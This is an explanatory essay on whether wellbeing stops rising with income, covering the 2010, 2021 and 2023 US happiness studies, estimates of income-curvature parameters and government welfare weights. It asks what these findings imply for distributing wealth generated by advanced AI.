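# Does Wellbeing Stop Rising with Income? The Evidence and What It Implies for Distributing AI-Generated Wealth

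## The question and the measures behind it

Within a country, richer people report higher wellbeing on average than poorer people. Economists and psychologists disagree about whether wellbeing keeps rising with income among people who are already well off. Some have found a plateau, most famously at about $75,000 a year in a 2010 American study, while others have found that wellbeing continues to rise up to the highest incomes in their data.

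If advanced AI produces a large amount of additional income and assets (AI-generated wealth, whoever owns it at first), governments will have to decide which use of it comes first. Whether wellbeing stops rising with income bears on that decision. Governments could start with a floor, a guaranteed minimum of income or services for everyone. They could put equality first and narrow the gaps between people at every level, including between the comfortable and the very rich. Or they could put growth first, enlarging the total as fast as possible and accepting that some people gain much more than others.

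Which of these does most for wellbeing depends on how much an extra dollar adds at different incomes. If wellbeing stops rising at some income, the best use of a surplus is to lift everyone to that level, and gaps among people already above it hardly matter. If wellbeing keeps rising but each dollar adds less than the one before, moving a dollar from a richer person to a poorer one raises total wellbeing whatever their incomes, so there is a reason to reduce inequality even among people who are well off. If a dollar did as much for a millionaire as for a cleaner, only the total amount of money would matter, and growth would be the best choice.

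### Why the question arises now

Most households live on their pay. The labour share is the part of national income paid to workers as wages and benefits; most of the rest goes to the owners of capital. In *We Won't be Missed*, the Yale economist Restrepo (2025) works out what happens to that share in an economy where computers can do all valuable work.

Restrepo's model has two premises. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives, in the sense that some finite amount of computing power, or compute, can replicate anything a worker does, with machines handling the physical part. And the stock of compute keeps growing without limit. Firms then automate every kind of work that growth depends on, such as producing energy or moving goods. People may keep some work that growth does not depend on, perhaps hospitality or live performance. In the simplest version, where growth depends on all work,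 output becomes

*Y* = *A*(*Q* + *H*)

Here *Q* is the economy's compute, *H* is the compute it would take to replace every human worker, and *A* is the output from one unit of compute. Labour and compute each earn what they add to output, so the labour share is *H*/(*Q* + *H*). *H* stays fixed while *Q* grows. Workers receive half of all income when *Q* equals *H* and 1% when *Q* is 99 times *H*, and their share approaches zero as *Q* keeps growing.

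The result does not include a timeline. Restrepo estimates the economy's present computing capacity at about 10²¹ operations a second, its long-run potential at perhaps 10⁵⁴, and a single human brain's capacity at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸. By these estimates, eight billion brains still have tens of thousands of times the capacity of all existing computers.

Labor's share of income can fall to near zero without wages doing the same. Restrepo also proves that total wages stay at least as high as before AGI, by imagining a group of workers who withdraw into a zone without it and produce as they used to. If their withdrawal raised total output, it would already have happened in a competitive economy, so the workers must add, and earn, at least as much outside the zone. The proof assumes that compute and human skill are the only scarce inputs, because otherwise people in the zone would have to bid against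 the AGI economy for land and energy. It also covers only total wages, so particular workers can still lose a great deal, and suddenly, if the software to replace them arrives when compute is already plentiful. As long-run remedies, Restrepo mentions either a universal income or treating compute as a public resource, like land, and sharing out what it earns.

Korinek (2024) is more pessimistic about wages in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*. In the baseline AGI scenario, which comes from joint work with the economist Donghyun Suh, machines can do everything within 20 years. Wages rise at first but collapse before automation is complete, while economic growth settles at 18% a year. In a business-as-usual scenario, where some tasks always remain too complex to automate, output grows about 2% a year and wages keep pace with the returns to capital. Much of the outcome therefore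 depends on whether the complexity of human work has a limit that AI can exceed, which nobody knows yet.

Korinek lists eight policy challenges and puts income distribution first. Pensions, unemployment insurance and, in many countries, health cover depend on having a job, so a society with little paid work would need to pay people some other way. Governments would have to find revenue from sources other than wages just as the demands on them grew. A few firms might come to control the most valuable systems. Distribution between countries is the hardest case, because poorer countries that depend on labour-intensive industry could lose their advantage, and no existing global institution could compensate them on a large scale. Within a rich country, Korinek thinks "a small sliver" of the extra output would be enough to compensate displaced workers fully, though doing so may be politically difficult.

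Economic growth has taken a long time to benefit most people before. The economist Stevenson, in *What Is There to Fear in a Post AGI World*, points to Britain between 1760 and 1840, when output per head rose while real wages stagnated. A typical person born as the new machinery spread had finished working before it brought much benefit to people like them.

American data already show employees' share of income falling. In the official annual series, the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Shares of gross domestic income*, employee compensation fell from 53.0% of gross domestic income in 2021 to 50.9% in 2025. International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) puts it at 49.6% in the third quarter of 2026. If the share for the whole of 2026 is below half, it will be the first such year since 1929, for which the Bureau gives 49.5%. Workers'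 combined pay can still rise while their share falls. If gross domestic income grows by 5% and their share falls from 50.9% to 49.6%, their combined pay rises by about 2.3%.

None of this shows that AI caused the fall in labor's share. Vaishali Garga and Giovanni Olivei, in the Boston Fed's *Market Power, Technological Change, and the Post-pandemic Labor Share Decline* (2026), date the first sharp fall to the late 1990s and early 2000s. They find that technological change explains some of the renewed fall since the pandemic, but technological change includes far more than AI. Axios's *The AI boom belongs to capital, not workers* (2026) adds weaker unions and foreign outsourcing to the likely causes over several decades. S&P Global (2026) names the growth of AI as a leading contributor since the pandemic, while Roytburg (2026), in *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low*, reports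 the view of Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, that the productivity gains so far predate AI. The timing gives Daco some support, because the largest yearly drop after 2021 in the official series came in 2022, from 53.0% to 51.7%, and ChatGPT appeared only at the end of that year. AI could well have more to do with the drop since 2025, but the labor share alone cannot show whether it does.

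### Two kinds of wellbeing

Surveys ask about wellbeing in two quite different ways, and much of the dispute over income comes from mixing them up.

Evaluative wellbeing is how people judge their life as a whole. The Gallup World Poll measures it by asking people to rate their life from 0, the worst possible life, to 10, the best possible. Life satisfaction questions also measure it, as does a question in the General Social Survey, a long-running American study. That question asks people how things are these days, all together, and offers the answers "very happy, pretty happy, or not too happy".

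Experienced wellbeing, or emotional wellbeing, is how people feel from moment to moment. A typical question is "How do you feel right now?", which people answer on a continuous scale. In experience sampling, researchers send such questions to people's phones repeatedly, at random times of the day, and average the answers. A cheaper method is to telephone people once and ask yes-or-no questions about whether they felt happiness, enjoyment or sadness for much of the previous day.

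These two ways of measuring feelings can give different results for the same person. Capra and Kniesner (2025) explain why in *Daniel Kahneman's Underappreciated Last Published Paper*. Memory gives too much weight to the most intense moment and the last one, and too little to how long a feeling lasted. Yes-or-no answers also hide differences among happy people. Someone who was mildly content yesterday and someone who was overjoyed both say yes, so the question detects misery much better than degrees of happiness. If most well-paid people already say yes, the results will look flat at high incomes however happy those people are.

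Experience sampling is expensive, people tend not to answer during certain activities, and it seldom captures rare events. Kahneman and colleagues therefore devised a compromise, the day reconstruction method, in which people divide the previous day into episodes and report how they felt in each. This method still relies on memory, but it produces many of the same patterns as experience sampling.

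It isn't obvious which kind of wellbeing a government should try to raise. A question about life as a whole may prompt people to think about their bank balance, which would exaggerate what money does for them. But people can reasonably value security or a child's prospects without feeling cheerful at a given moment. Some things people care about fit neither measure well. Stevenson cites Gallup data from 132 countries in which life satisfaction was higher in rich nations, while the sense that life has an important purpose or meaning was higher in poor ones. The psychologists Shigehiro Oishi and Ed Diener found that this second pattern disappeared once they accounted for how religious people were. Whatever the explanation, a finding about income and one measure may not hold for another.

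### Percentiles and correlations

An average can hide large differences between people, so some of the studies use percentiles. For example, researchers might take 1,000 people who earn about $50,000 a year and 1,000 who earn about $200,000, and rank each group from least to most happy. The 150th person from the bottom of each group is at its 15th happiness percentile. If the 15th-percentile scores in the two groups are nearly the same, higher income goes with little extra wellbeing among unhappy people, even if the 85th-percentile scores are far apart.

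Capra and Kniesner report that, in a 2023 reanalysis of experience-sampling data, wellbeing levelled off as income rose mainly among the least happy 20%. This group is the least happy fifth at each income level, not the poorest fifth of the population. The reanalysis did not follow the same unhappy people as their pay rose.

A correlation measures how closely two quantities move together, from −1 (perfectly opposed) through 0 (no straight-line relationship) to 1 (perfectly matched). Some studies of income and feelings find correlations near 0.1, which is weak. At 0.1, income accounts for about 1% (0.1 squared) of the variation in wellbeing between people. If both quantities follow bell curves, about 53 of every 100 people in the richer half of the population are also in the happier half, compared with 47 of every 100 in the poorer half.

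Income and wellbeing are much more strongly correlated across country averages than across individuals. Stevenson reports a correlation of roughly 0.8 between a nation's average life satisfaction and the logarithm of its income per head. She also reports that a given percentage rise in income goes with a similar gain in wellbeing within countries and between them. The correlation can differ while the gain stays similar because correlation reflects how widely the data scatter around the line, and averaging over thousands of people cancels out the effects of temperament, marriage and illness that cause much of that scatter. The size of the gain is the number that matters for a policy that reaches millions of people. Neither number shows whether the gain from a given percentage rise changes at higher incomes.

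### From survey answers to a policy

Careful readers of this research draw opposite conclusions about policy. Stevenson argues that moving income from rich to poor raises average wellbeing, because each extra dollar adds less to a person's wellbeing the more they already have. Capra and Kniesner argue that the 2023 reanalysis does not support the claim that the value of extra income falls in this way. They would keep redistribution out of the cost-benefit analysis of regulations and leave it to taxes and transfers.

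Part of this conflict comes from how income gains are measured. When wellbeing rises by the same amount with every doubling of income, an extra dollar raises it ten times as much for someone with an income of $20,000 as for someone with an income of $200,000. A line that never flattens on a chart of percentage gains is therefore compatible with Stevenson's argument, and she has the stronger case on this point.

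But getting the units right takes nobody all the way from a survey to a policy. The argument needs five premises:

1. The shape of the curve. Someone has to know what another dollar adds at each level of income, and in particular whether it ever adds nothing. The data also have to reach the incomes in question, which AI could push well past anything in today's surveys.
2. Causation. Most surveys compare different people at different incomes. Good health or a sunny temperament may bring both higher pay and higher wellbeing, in which case a cheque will not turn a poorer person into a happier one to the extent the comparison suggests. A cheque also comes without a job attached, for better or worse.
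3. The role of comparison with others. If people care about their income relative to their neighbours', raising everyone's income together does less than raising one person's. Narrowing a gap could then also affect people whose own income hasn't changed.
4. Comparability of answers. One person's 7 has to mean roughly what another's does, and the step from 3 to 4 has to be worth about as much as the step from 8 to 9. Researchers see only the number, and not the rule by which someone turned a feeling into it.
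5. A rule for adding up people's gains. Simple addition counts a point of wellbeing the same whoever receives it. Another rule might give extra weight to the worst off, or refuse to let many small pleasures outweigh one person's misery. No survey can supply this premise, because it is a moral judgement.

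## What it means for wellbeing to level off

People who say that wellbeing levels off as income rises may be making any of four claims:

1. Each extra dollar adds less wellbeing than the one before.
2. Wellbeing rises with the logarithm of income, so each doubling of income adds the same amount.
3. Wellbeing approaches a ceiling, getting ever closer without reaching it.
4. Wellbeing stops rising at a threshold, and money beyond that adds nothing.

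The four claims are easy to confuse because, on a chart with income in dollars along the bottom, each can produce a line that rises steeply and then nearly flattens. But only a threshold means that further income adds nothing to wellbeing. It is much easier to show that extra dollars add less than to show that they add nothing, and people often mistake evidence of the first for evidence of the second.

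### The formulas

The marginal utility of income is the wellbeing a person gains from one more dollar at a given income. On a chart of wellbeing against income in dollars, it is the slope of the line at that income.

If wellbeing rises with the logarithm of income, then

*W* = *a* + *b* ln *Y*

where *W* is wellbeing, *Y* is income and ln is the natural logarithm. The constant *a* sets the overall level, and *b* sets how strongly wellbeing responds to income. The dollar value is *b*/*Y*, so it halves whenever income doubles. It becomes tiny at high incomes, but it never reaches zero, and *W* has no upper limit. Each doubling of income adds 0.69*b*, whether it takes someone from $20,000 to $40,000 or from $20 million to $40 million.

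The logarithm is one member of a larger family of curves:

*W* = *Y*^(1 − *η*) / (1 − *η*)

Here the dollar value is *Y*^(−*η*). The curvature, *η* (eta), is about the percentage by which the dollar value falls when income rises by 1%. If *η* is 0, a dollar is worth the same to everyone. If *η* is between 0 and 1, the dollar value falls as income rises, but more slowly than on the logarithmic curve. If *η* is 1, the wellbeing formula would divide by zero, so the logarithm replaces it.

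When the parameter is above 1, the curve has a ceiling. *W* is negative and rises towards zero as income grows, but it never passes zero, however large *Y* becomes. The minus sign has no meaning in itself, because adding the same constant to everyone's wellbeing doesn't change any comparison between incomes.

Even if wellbeing has a ceiling, it can be a long way off. At *η* = 2, each doubling of income halves the remaining distance to it. At *η* = 1.26, a well-known estimate from wellbeing surveys, income has to rise about 14-fold to halve the distance, so someone on $50,000 would need roughly $720,000 to get halfway from their current wellbeing to the ceiling.

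A threshold needs a formula in two parts. With the threshold at income *T*, and a logarithmic curve below it,

*W* = *a* + *b* ln *Y* when *Y* is below *T*

*W* = *a* + *b* ln *T* when *Y* is at or above *T*

The value of an extra dollar is *b*/*Y* up to the threshold *T* and zero after it, which is satiation in the strict sense. It would be odd for a person's wellbeing to work this way. With *T* at $75,000, the last dollar before the threshold would do some good and the next would do none. It is more believable that different people reach their thresholds at different incomes. Average wellbeing would then flatten gradually, and would look much like a curve approaching a ceiling until nearly everyone had passed their threshold.

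The shapes differ most at incomes that few surveys cover. Suppose an extra dollar adds the same amount of wellbeing at $50,000 on three curves: a logarithmic one, one with a ceiling (*η* = 1.26), and one that is logarithmic up to a threshold of $75,000 and flat above it. Going from $100,000 to $200,000 adds 0.69*b* on the logarithmic curve, 0.53*b* on the curve with a ceiling, and nothing on the curve with a threshold. Going from $10 million to $20 million adds 0.69*b*, 0.16*b* and nothing, respectively. A survey of people earning up to $200,000 could probably rule out the threshold if it's false, but would have much more trouble distinguishing the logarithmic curve from the one with a ceiling. Those two curves lead to quite different expectations about a society of multimillionaires.

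### Why a straight line can hide a falling dollar value

Suppose wellbeing follows the logarithmic curve, and two people each receive an extra $10,000 a year. One has an income of $25,000 and the other has $200,000.

The first person's wellbeing rises by *b* ln(35,000/25,000), which is 0.336*b*. The second person's rises by *b* ln(210,000/200,000), which is 0.049*b*. The same $10,000 therefore raises the poorer person's wellbeing about seven times as much. For a single dollar the ratio would be eight, the same as the ratio of their incomes. It is a little lower for $10,000 because each extra dollar adds noticeably less to the poorer person's wellbeing as their income rises. With *η* = 1.26 in place of the logarithm, the ratio for $10,000 would be about 11.

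Researchers often plot income on a log axis, where equal distances stand for equal ratios of income, because incomes are so spread out. The step from $25,000 to $50,000 is then as wide as the step from $200,000 to $400,000. Wellbeing on the logarithmic curve rises by 0.69*b* in each step, so the curve becomes a straight line. But the first step takes an extra $25,000 and the second takes an extra $200,000. A straight line on a log axis therefore means that the value of an extra dollar halves each time income doubles. If an extra dollar were worth the same to everyone, the line would bend upwards, more and more steeply.

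Readers can make the opposite mistake with charts that show income in ordinary dollars, where a logarithmic curve can look like a plateau. *The Marginal Utility of Income* (Layard, Mayraz and Nickell, 2007) plots Americans' answers to the General Social Survey's happiness question against household income, once on a dollar axis and once on a log axis. On the dollar axis, happiness rises quickly at first and then more slowly. The log chart also adjusts for factors such as age, education and marriage, and its points lie close to a straight line except at the extremes of income.

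A threshold is easy to see on a log axis because the line would rise and then turn flat. With a ceiling, the line would flatten gradually, and if *η* were only slightly above 1, the bend would be hard to see.

A study can also find a threshold that isn't there because it compares incomes that are too close together. In the six surveys that Layard and colleagues use, the value of *b* around average income is between 0.35 and 0.81 of a point on a scale from 0 to 10. If *b* is 0.6, an extra $10,000 at $200,000 raises wellbeing by about 0.03 of a point. If people with the same income differ from one another with a standard deviation of 2 points, a researcher would need more than 35,000 people at each of the two incomes to distinguish a gap that small clearly from chance. Comparing $200,000 with $400,000 would take fewer than 200 at each. So "no significant increase above $200,000" could mean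 either satiation or that the study had little chance of detecting an increase.

### Estimates of the curvature

The size of *b* matters a great deal when, for example, a government is deciding whether to spend its next billion on incomes or on mental health care. How to divide income among people depends on *η* instead, because *b* multiplies everyone's gain by the same factor. The ratio of seven in the example above is the same whatever *b* is.

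For a long time economists mostly assumed a value for *η*. Daniel Bernoulli, who introduced the mathematical idea of utility in 1738, used the logarithm, as Hugh Dalton did in 1920 in early work on measuring inequality. Later researchers tried to infer *η* from the risks people take, but their estimates varied widely. Layard and colleagues cite a study of game shows in which contestants behaved almost as if *η* were zero, and a study of insurance purchases with an estimate above 10.

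They estimate it from survey answers instead. Their data come from four surveys of different people each time and two that follow the same people from year to year, covering more than 50 countries between 1972 and 2005. After exclusions, they have about 212,000 answers from people aged 30 to 55. They convert the answers to a scale from 0 to 10 and adjust for sex, age, education, marital status, employment, and the country and year of the survey. Then they find which value of *η* between 0 and 3 fits best.

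The best fit is between 1.19 and 1.34 in all six surveys. Pooling them gives 1.26, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.16 to 1.37. The result is similar for men (1.22) and women (1.26), and for people under and over 42. The pooled estimate falls only slightly, to 1.24, when Layard and colleagues allow for the possibility that people squeeze their answers together near the top of the scale.

The surveys agree impressively well, given their different questions, languages and countries. Pooled, they suggest that the logarithm slightly overstates how much extra money improves the wellbeing of better-off people. But in four of the six surveys taken alone, the confidence interval includes 1, the value that corresponds to the logarithm.

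An estimate above 1 implies a ceiling, as a matter of algebra. I would be a mistake to treat it as evidence of one.

Layard and colleagues assume that *η* is the same at every income, so they could not have found a threshold. They also exclude the 5% of people whose incomes are highest for someone with their characteristics and the 5% whose incomes are lowest, partly because those incomes may be errors or one-off fluctuations. In the four surveys that record income only in bands, they assign everyone in the top band an income 1.5 times its lower limit. These choices are sensible for studying ordinary incomes, but they leave very little information about the rich. The survey questions are about life as a whole, so the estimate applies only to evaluative wellbeing.

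Other methods mostly give higher numbers. Freeman and Groom (2026), in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, collect British estimates made in several ways:

- Income tax implies about 1.5, on the assumption that Parliament sets rates so that every taxpayer gives up the same amount of wellbeing. Under that assumption *η* equals ln(1 − marginal tax rate) divided by ln(1 − average tax rate). Someone who pays 20% of their income in tax, and 30% on the last pound, would imply a value of 1.6.
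- The way total consumption responds to interest rates implies about 1.6.
- Insurance purchases imply about 2.2.

Pooling these estimates with a wellbeing estimate of 1.32 gives 1.53. For the question here, I put less weight on the pooled figure than on the wellbeing estimate, because tax rates also reflect political bargaining and the need for revenue, and someone's dislike of risk differs from how much better off they feel with more money. Freeman and Groom have similar reservations and settle on 1.25 as a judgement that draws on all the evidence, with a plausible range of 1 to 1.5.

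The choice of *η* within that range makes a moderate difference. If one person is twice as rich as another, an extra pound does 50% as much for the richer person at *η* = 1, 42% as much at 1.25 and 35% as much at 1.5. The choice matters proportionally more when the income gap is larger. For someone ten times as rich, the figures are 10%, 6% and 3%.

### How governments use the number

The British government already uses *η* to compare policies. HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), its guide to judging the costs and benefits of public spending, lets officials multiply each group's gains by a welfare weight:

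weight = (national median income / group's median income)^1.3

Both incomes are adjusted for household size and make-up. A group with half the national median income gets a weight of about 2.5, so £1,000 for them counts as £2,460. A group with twice the median gets a weight of about 0.4, so £1,000 counts as £410. Officials must also show the unweighted figures so that ministers can see how much the weights change the result.

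The Treasury uses a different value when it compares people across time. If people in the future are richer, an extra pound will benefit them less than it benefits people today, which is one reason to give future benefits less weight. HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026) sets the curvature at 1.0, while citing estimates of 1.3 and 1.5. With expected growth of 2% a year, a curvature of 1.0 accounts for 2 percentage points of the standard 3.5% discount rate. A curvature of 1.3 would contribute 2.6 points.

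One reason to keep the two numbers separate is that fairness between people alive now and fairness between generations are different questions. Still, Freeman and Groom, whose review the Treasury commissioned, recommended in June 2026 that it use 1.25 for both, mainly for simplicity. The Treasury can accept or reject the advice, and its formal response is in *Green Book Discount Rate Review 2026* (2026). The values 1.3 and 1.0 come from the February 2026 guidance, which predates the recommendation.

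The United States adopted a similar formula and then dropped it. Circular A-4 is the White House Office of Management and Budget's guidance to agencies on weighing the costs and benefits of regulations. A revision of 9 November 2023 allowed agencies to weight gains by income, with an exponent of 1.4. *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* reports that the revision applied to newly proposed rules from March 2024 until the Office rescinded it in February 2025 and restored the 2003 version. *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* (Vought, 2025) rescinded the revised companion guidance on federal programmes in April 2025 and restored the 1992 version.

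Agencies had little time to use the weights. The first analysis in the Federal Register to include them came out in 2024, according to the Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Distributional weighting in benefit cost analysis is practical and effective* (2025), whose author worked on that analysis at the Food and Drug Administration. Capra and Kniesner want to keep such weights out of regulatory analysis. The weights are out for now, but because of a change of administration, which is not evidence about the value of *η*.

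### What each shape implies once everyone is rich

While many people are poor, the four shapes have similar implications for distributing wealth, because under all of them the poorest people gain most from an extra dollar. The implications differ once nobody is poor, for example if AI-generated wealth has raised the lowest income in a country to $200,000 a year while some people have many millions.

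If wellbeing stops rising at an income of $75,000, neither growth nor redistribution adds any once everyone earns that much. If it rises with the logarithm of income, both still help. An extra dollar adds ten times as much wellbeing for someone earning $1 million as for someone earning $10 million, so redistribution between them raises the total, and doubling everyone's income adds the same amount of wellbeing however much they already earn.

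The implications of a ceiling are less obvious. With *η* = 1.26, an extra dollar does about 2% as much for a person on $1 million as for someone on $50,000, and about 0.1% as much for a person on $10 million. The person on $1 million gains 18 times as much from the dollar as the person on $10 million, so the case for moving it looks even stronger than on the logarithmic curve, but neither gains much. At some income, more equality and growth would still do some good, but they would matter less than almost anything else a government could do.

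The table counts only what people's own income does for their wellbeing, and leaves out any effect of comparing themselves with others.

| Shape | Floor | Equality | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each dollar adds less, with nothing more known | Raising it helps the people who gain most per dollar | Helps, by an unknown amount | Helps, by an unknown amount |
| Logarithmic (*η* = 1) | No natural level at which to stop raising it | Valuable at every income | Each doubling adds the same amount, without limit |
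| Ceiling (*η* above 1) | A high enough floor secures most of the possible wellbeing | Always helps, but the gains shrink towards zero | Always helps, but the total still to be gained is limited |
| Threshold | Raise everyone to the threshold, then stop | Pointless above the threshold | Pointless once everyone is above the threshold |

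## Three studies of income and happiness in the United States

Much of the argument about a plateau comes from three American studies of experienced wellbeing, usually called happiness in the papers. A 2010 study found a plateau at about $75,000 a year, and a 2021 study that measured feelings differently found none. In 2023, researchers from both studies published a joint reanalysis of the 2021 data, concluding that average happiness keeps rising with income, while the happiness of the least happy people levels off at about $100,000.

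All three studies use the logarithm of income, so the disagreement does not come from charts with a dollar axis.

### The $75,000 plateau

Kahneman and Deaton (2010), in *High income improves evaluation of life but not emotional well-being*, analysed more than 450,000 responses from 2008 and 2009 to a survey in which the polling company Gallup telephoned about 1,000 US residents a day. Respondents answered yes or no when asked whether they had experienced certain feelings "during a lot of the day yesterday". Kahneman and Deaton averaged the answers about happiness, enjoyment and smiling into a score for positive feelings. They averaged sadness and worry into another score and kept stress separate. Respondents also rated their lives on a ladder from 0 to 10, which measures evaluative wellbeing.

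Gallup recorded income in brackets. The highest three, converted to yearly amounts, were $60,000 to $90,000, $90,000 to $120,000, and more than $120,000. The table shows how the average answers differ between neighbouring brackets. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

| Measure | $90,000–$120,000 compared with $60,000–$90,000 | Over $120,000 compared with $90,000–$120,000 |
|---|---|---|
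| Positive feelings | 0.82 percentage points more* | 0.35 points more |
| Sadness and worry | 1.31 points less* | 0.13 points more |
| Stress | 0.16 points more | 0.55 points more |
| Ladder (0 to 10) | 0.23 higher* | 0.23 higher* |

Each bracket contains at least 40,000 people, so even small differences should be visible. But above $90,000, only ladder scores clearly improve. Kahneman and Deaton reason that if people in the top two brackets feel the same, everyone in both must be past the satiation point. People between $60,000 and $90,000 feel slightly worse than those just above them, so the satiation point must lie in that bracket.

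The famous figure of $75,000 is the midpoint of the bracket, and nothing in the data favours it over $65,000 or $85,000. The survey supports only the conclusion that average scores stop improving at some income no higher than $90,000.

The evidence for a plateau is also stronger for bad feelings than for good ones. Given the paper's margins of error, positive feelings could rise by as much as another 0.7 of a percentage point above $120,000, nearly matching the rise one bracket lower. Sadness and worry could fall by only about 0.3 of a point, compared with 1.3 points one bracket lower.

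Kahneman and Deaton suggest, but did not test, that an income of $75,000 might be enough for people to do what matters most to their feelings, such as spending time with people they like, avoiding pain and enjoying leisure. They also warn against confusing differences between people with changes in one person's life. Someone whose pay rises from $100,000 to $150,000 may well be delighted. The survey shows only that people with a stable income of $150,000 feel no better day to day than those with a stable $100,000, as measured by the survey's questions.

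The averages understate the distress at low incomes, because poverty and misfortune seem to make each other worse. Among people in households with less than $1,000 a month, reports of sadness and worry averaged 70% for those who had a headache the day before and 38% for those who did not. In households with at least $3,000 a month, the averages were 38% and 19%, so a better-off person with a headache was about as likely to report a lot of sadness or worry as a poor person without one.

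The steady rise on the ladder matters as much for policy as the plateau in feelings. The 2010 results support raising everyone to the threshold and stopping there if a government wants people to feel better from day to day. They give no reason to stop if it wants people to rate their lives more highly, because the same percentage rise in income goes with the same step up the ladder for rich and poor. In *Does Money Buy Happiness?*, a short summary of their findings, Kahneman and Deaton (2010) decline to say which kind of wellbeing should count for more, but they think reducing the suffering of very unhappy people would meet fewer objections than making happy people happier.

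### Feelings at random moments

*Experienced well-being rises with income, even above $75,000 per year* (Killingsworth, 2021) used experience sampling, so people did not have to remember how they had felt. A phone app asked them how they felt, usually three times a day, and they answered on a continuous scale from "very bad" to "very good" instead of yes or no. Killingsworth collected 1,725,994 reports from 33,391 employed American adults, about 50 each, and averaged each person's reports. People had stated their household income earlier, so the study did not remind them of money just before asking how they felt.

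Killingsworth looked for a plateau by comparing people with incomes up to $80,000 with people above that level. The slope of experienced wellbeing against log income was 0.109 in the lower group and 0.110 in the higher one. If wellbeing had plateaued at $75,000, the slope in the higher group would have been close to zero.

Life satisfaction, the study's measure of evaluative wellbeing, also rose linearly with log income. Its correlation with log income was 0.17, compared with 0.09 for experienced wellbeing. Income was therefore more closely related to how people judge their lives than to how they feel, as in the Gallup survey. But Killingsworth found no income at which the two kinds of wellbeing diverged.

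Some participants also answered questions in the app about twelve specific feelings. Below $80,000, people with higher incomes reported less of all seven negative feelings. Above $80,000, they reported feeling less sad, bored, bad and upset, but there was no clear difference in fear, anger or stress. They still reported more of all five positive feelings, such as pride and interest. Higher income thus had more to do with avoiding bad feelings below $80,000 and with having good ones above it. This was an early hint of how the 2010 and 2021 results might fit together.

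Killingsworth also tested factors that might explain why income and wellbeing go together, called statistical mediators, by adding each to the regression and seeing how much of the slope remained. Adding people's answers about how much they felt in control of their lives reduced the slope from 0.105 to 0.027, so a sense of control could account for 74% of the association. Trouble paying regular bills could account for 38%, and the two explanations overlap. Shortage of time worked in the opposite direction, because people with higher incomes were more likely to say they had too little time.

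The figure for control is weaker evidence than it looks, because people who feel good for other reasons may also feel more in control. Adding sense of control to the regression would then shrink the slope even if money gave nobody any control.

The slope also varied greatly with how important people considered money. It was 0.149 for people who rated money as much more important than average (one standard deviation above the mean) and 0.035 for people who rated it as much less important. People with low incomes were happier if money mattered little to them, while people with high incomes were happier if it mattered a lot.

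The study's main weakness is its sample. People chose to use the app, their median age was 33, and only 36% were men. Killingsworth replies that their incomes were distributed much like those in the US census, and that their life satisfaction followed the same straight line as in representative surveys. An unrepresentative sample is unlikely to have produced that straight line by coincidence, so the reply is persuasive about the line's shape, but less so about its steepness.

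The main analysis also leaves out everyone without a job, which limits its relevance to sharing income in an economy with little paid work. When Killingsworth included all 41,319 Americans in the data, whatever their age, income or employment, the slope was 0.076 up to $80,000 and 0.101 above it. So the lack of a plateau does not depend on excluding people without jobs. But most of the larger sample was still employed, and it cannot show how a whole society living on transfers would feel.

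The study also provides little evidence about the rich. About 91% of participants had household incomes below $200,000. Only 1.2%, or roughly 400 people, had incomes above $500,000, and Killingsworth treated all of them as if they had $625,000.

### Why the Gallup questions measured unhappiness

A measure has a ceiling effect when so many people get the highest possible score that it can't distinguish between them. Killingsworth pointed out in 2021 that the Gallup questions about positive feelings had this problem. Even among people with the lowest incomes, more than 70% of responses were at the maximum, and at higher incomes well over 80% were. In the app data, only 5.5% of responses were at the top of the scale. Because each person's score was an average of many reports, almost nobody had the highest possible score.

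Suppose 89 of 100 people with incomes of $100,000 say they felt happy for much of yesterday, and 11 say they did not. At $200,000, the 89 might feel far better, but they can only say yes again. The share who say yes can rise only if some of the 11 change their answer. If it stays at 89%, the number of people without a happy day has stopped falling, but the happiness of the other 89 could be rising, flat or falling slightly.

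*Income and emotional well-being* (Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers, 2023) compares the Gallup questions to a dementia test, which measures how severe someone's dementia is but can't show how clever people with perfect scores are.

The 2010 conclusion might have been right if it had been stated in terms of unhappiness. "Happiness stops rising at $75,000" and "unhappiness stops falling at $75,000" describe the same numbers, but people take the first to be about everyone and the second to be about unhappy people. The plateau is still there, but the ceiling effect limits it to people who were unhappy enough to answer no to the questions about good feelings or yes to the questions about bad ones.

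### The search for an unhappy minority

The 2023 paper was an adversarial collaboration, in which researchers who disagree work together instead of publishing attacks on each other. In his lecture *Adversarial Collaboration*, Kahneman recalls developing the method because he disliked the usual exchange of critiques and replies, and says the method seldom changes anyone's mind. Barbara Mellers, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania who had been the arbiter of an earlier adversarial collaboration, took a similar role in this one. Deaton did not take part, and Killingsworth and colleagues say readers should not assume he endorses their conclusions.

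Kahneman began by conceding that experience sampling was the best way to measure feelings, and that average happiness in Killingsworth's data rose steadily with log income. Killingsworth conceded that the 2010 plateau was a real pattern, which a good enough study should be able to reproduce. If both were right, the plateau had to be somewhere in Killingsworth's data, hidden by the average.

They proposed that an unhappy minority becomes less unhappy as income rises, but only up to a threshold. In the happier majority, happiness continues to rise with income even at high incomes.

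To set the threshold for this test, they took the top of the 2010 bracket, $90,000, and adjusted it for inflation to $97,000, because Killingsworth had gathered data between 2009 and 2015. That figure fell in Killingsworth's income band of $90,000 to $100,000, so they divided the sample at $100,000. They did not estimate the best dividing line from the data. If they had started from the bracket's midpoint of $75,000, the same adjustment would have given about $81,000.

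Killingsworth and colleagues then used quantile regression, which fits a line to a chosen percentile of happiness at each income, whereas ordinary regression fits a line to the average. They calculated one slope for incomes up to $100,000 and another for incomes above it. The table gives their results for the less happy part of the sample. A higher slope means that a given percentage rise in income goes with a larger rise in happiness.

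| Happiness percentile | Slope up to $100,000 | Slope above $100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 5th (least happy) | 2.34 | 0.25 |
| 10th | 1.75 | 0.52 |
| 15th | 1.90 | 0.34 |
| 20th | 1.84 | 0.62 |
| 25th | 1.52 | 1.12 |
| 30th | 1.33 | 1.21 |
| 35th | 1.26 | 1.21 |

At the 15th percentile of happiness, the slope falls from 1.90 to 0.34, and a drop that large would be very unlikely to arise by chance (P = 0.0002). At the 30th percentile it hardly changes, from 1.33 to 1.21. The flattening disappears between the 20th and 25th percentiles, so the authors describe it as confined to the least happy 15% to 20%.

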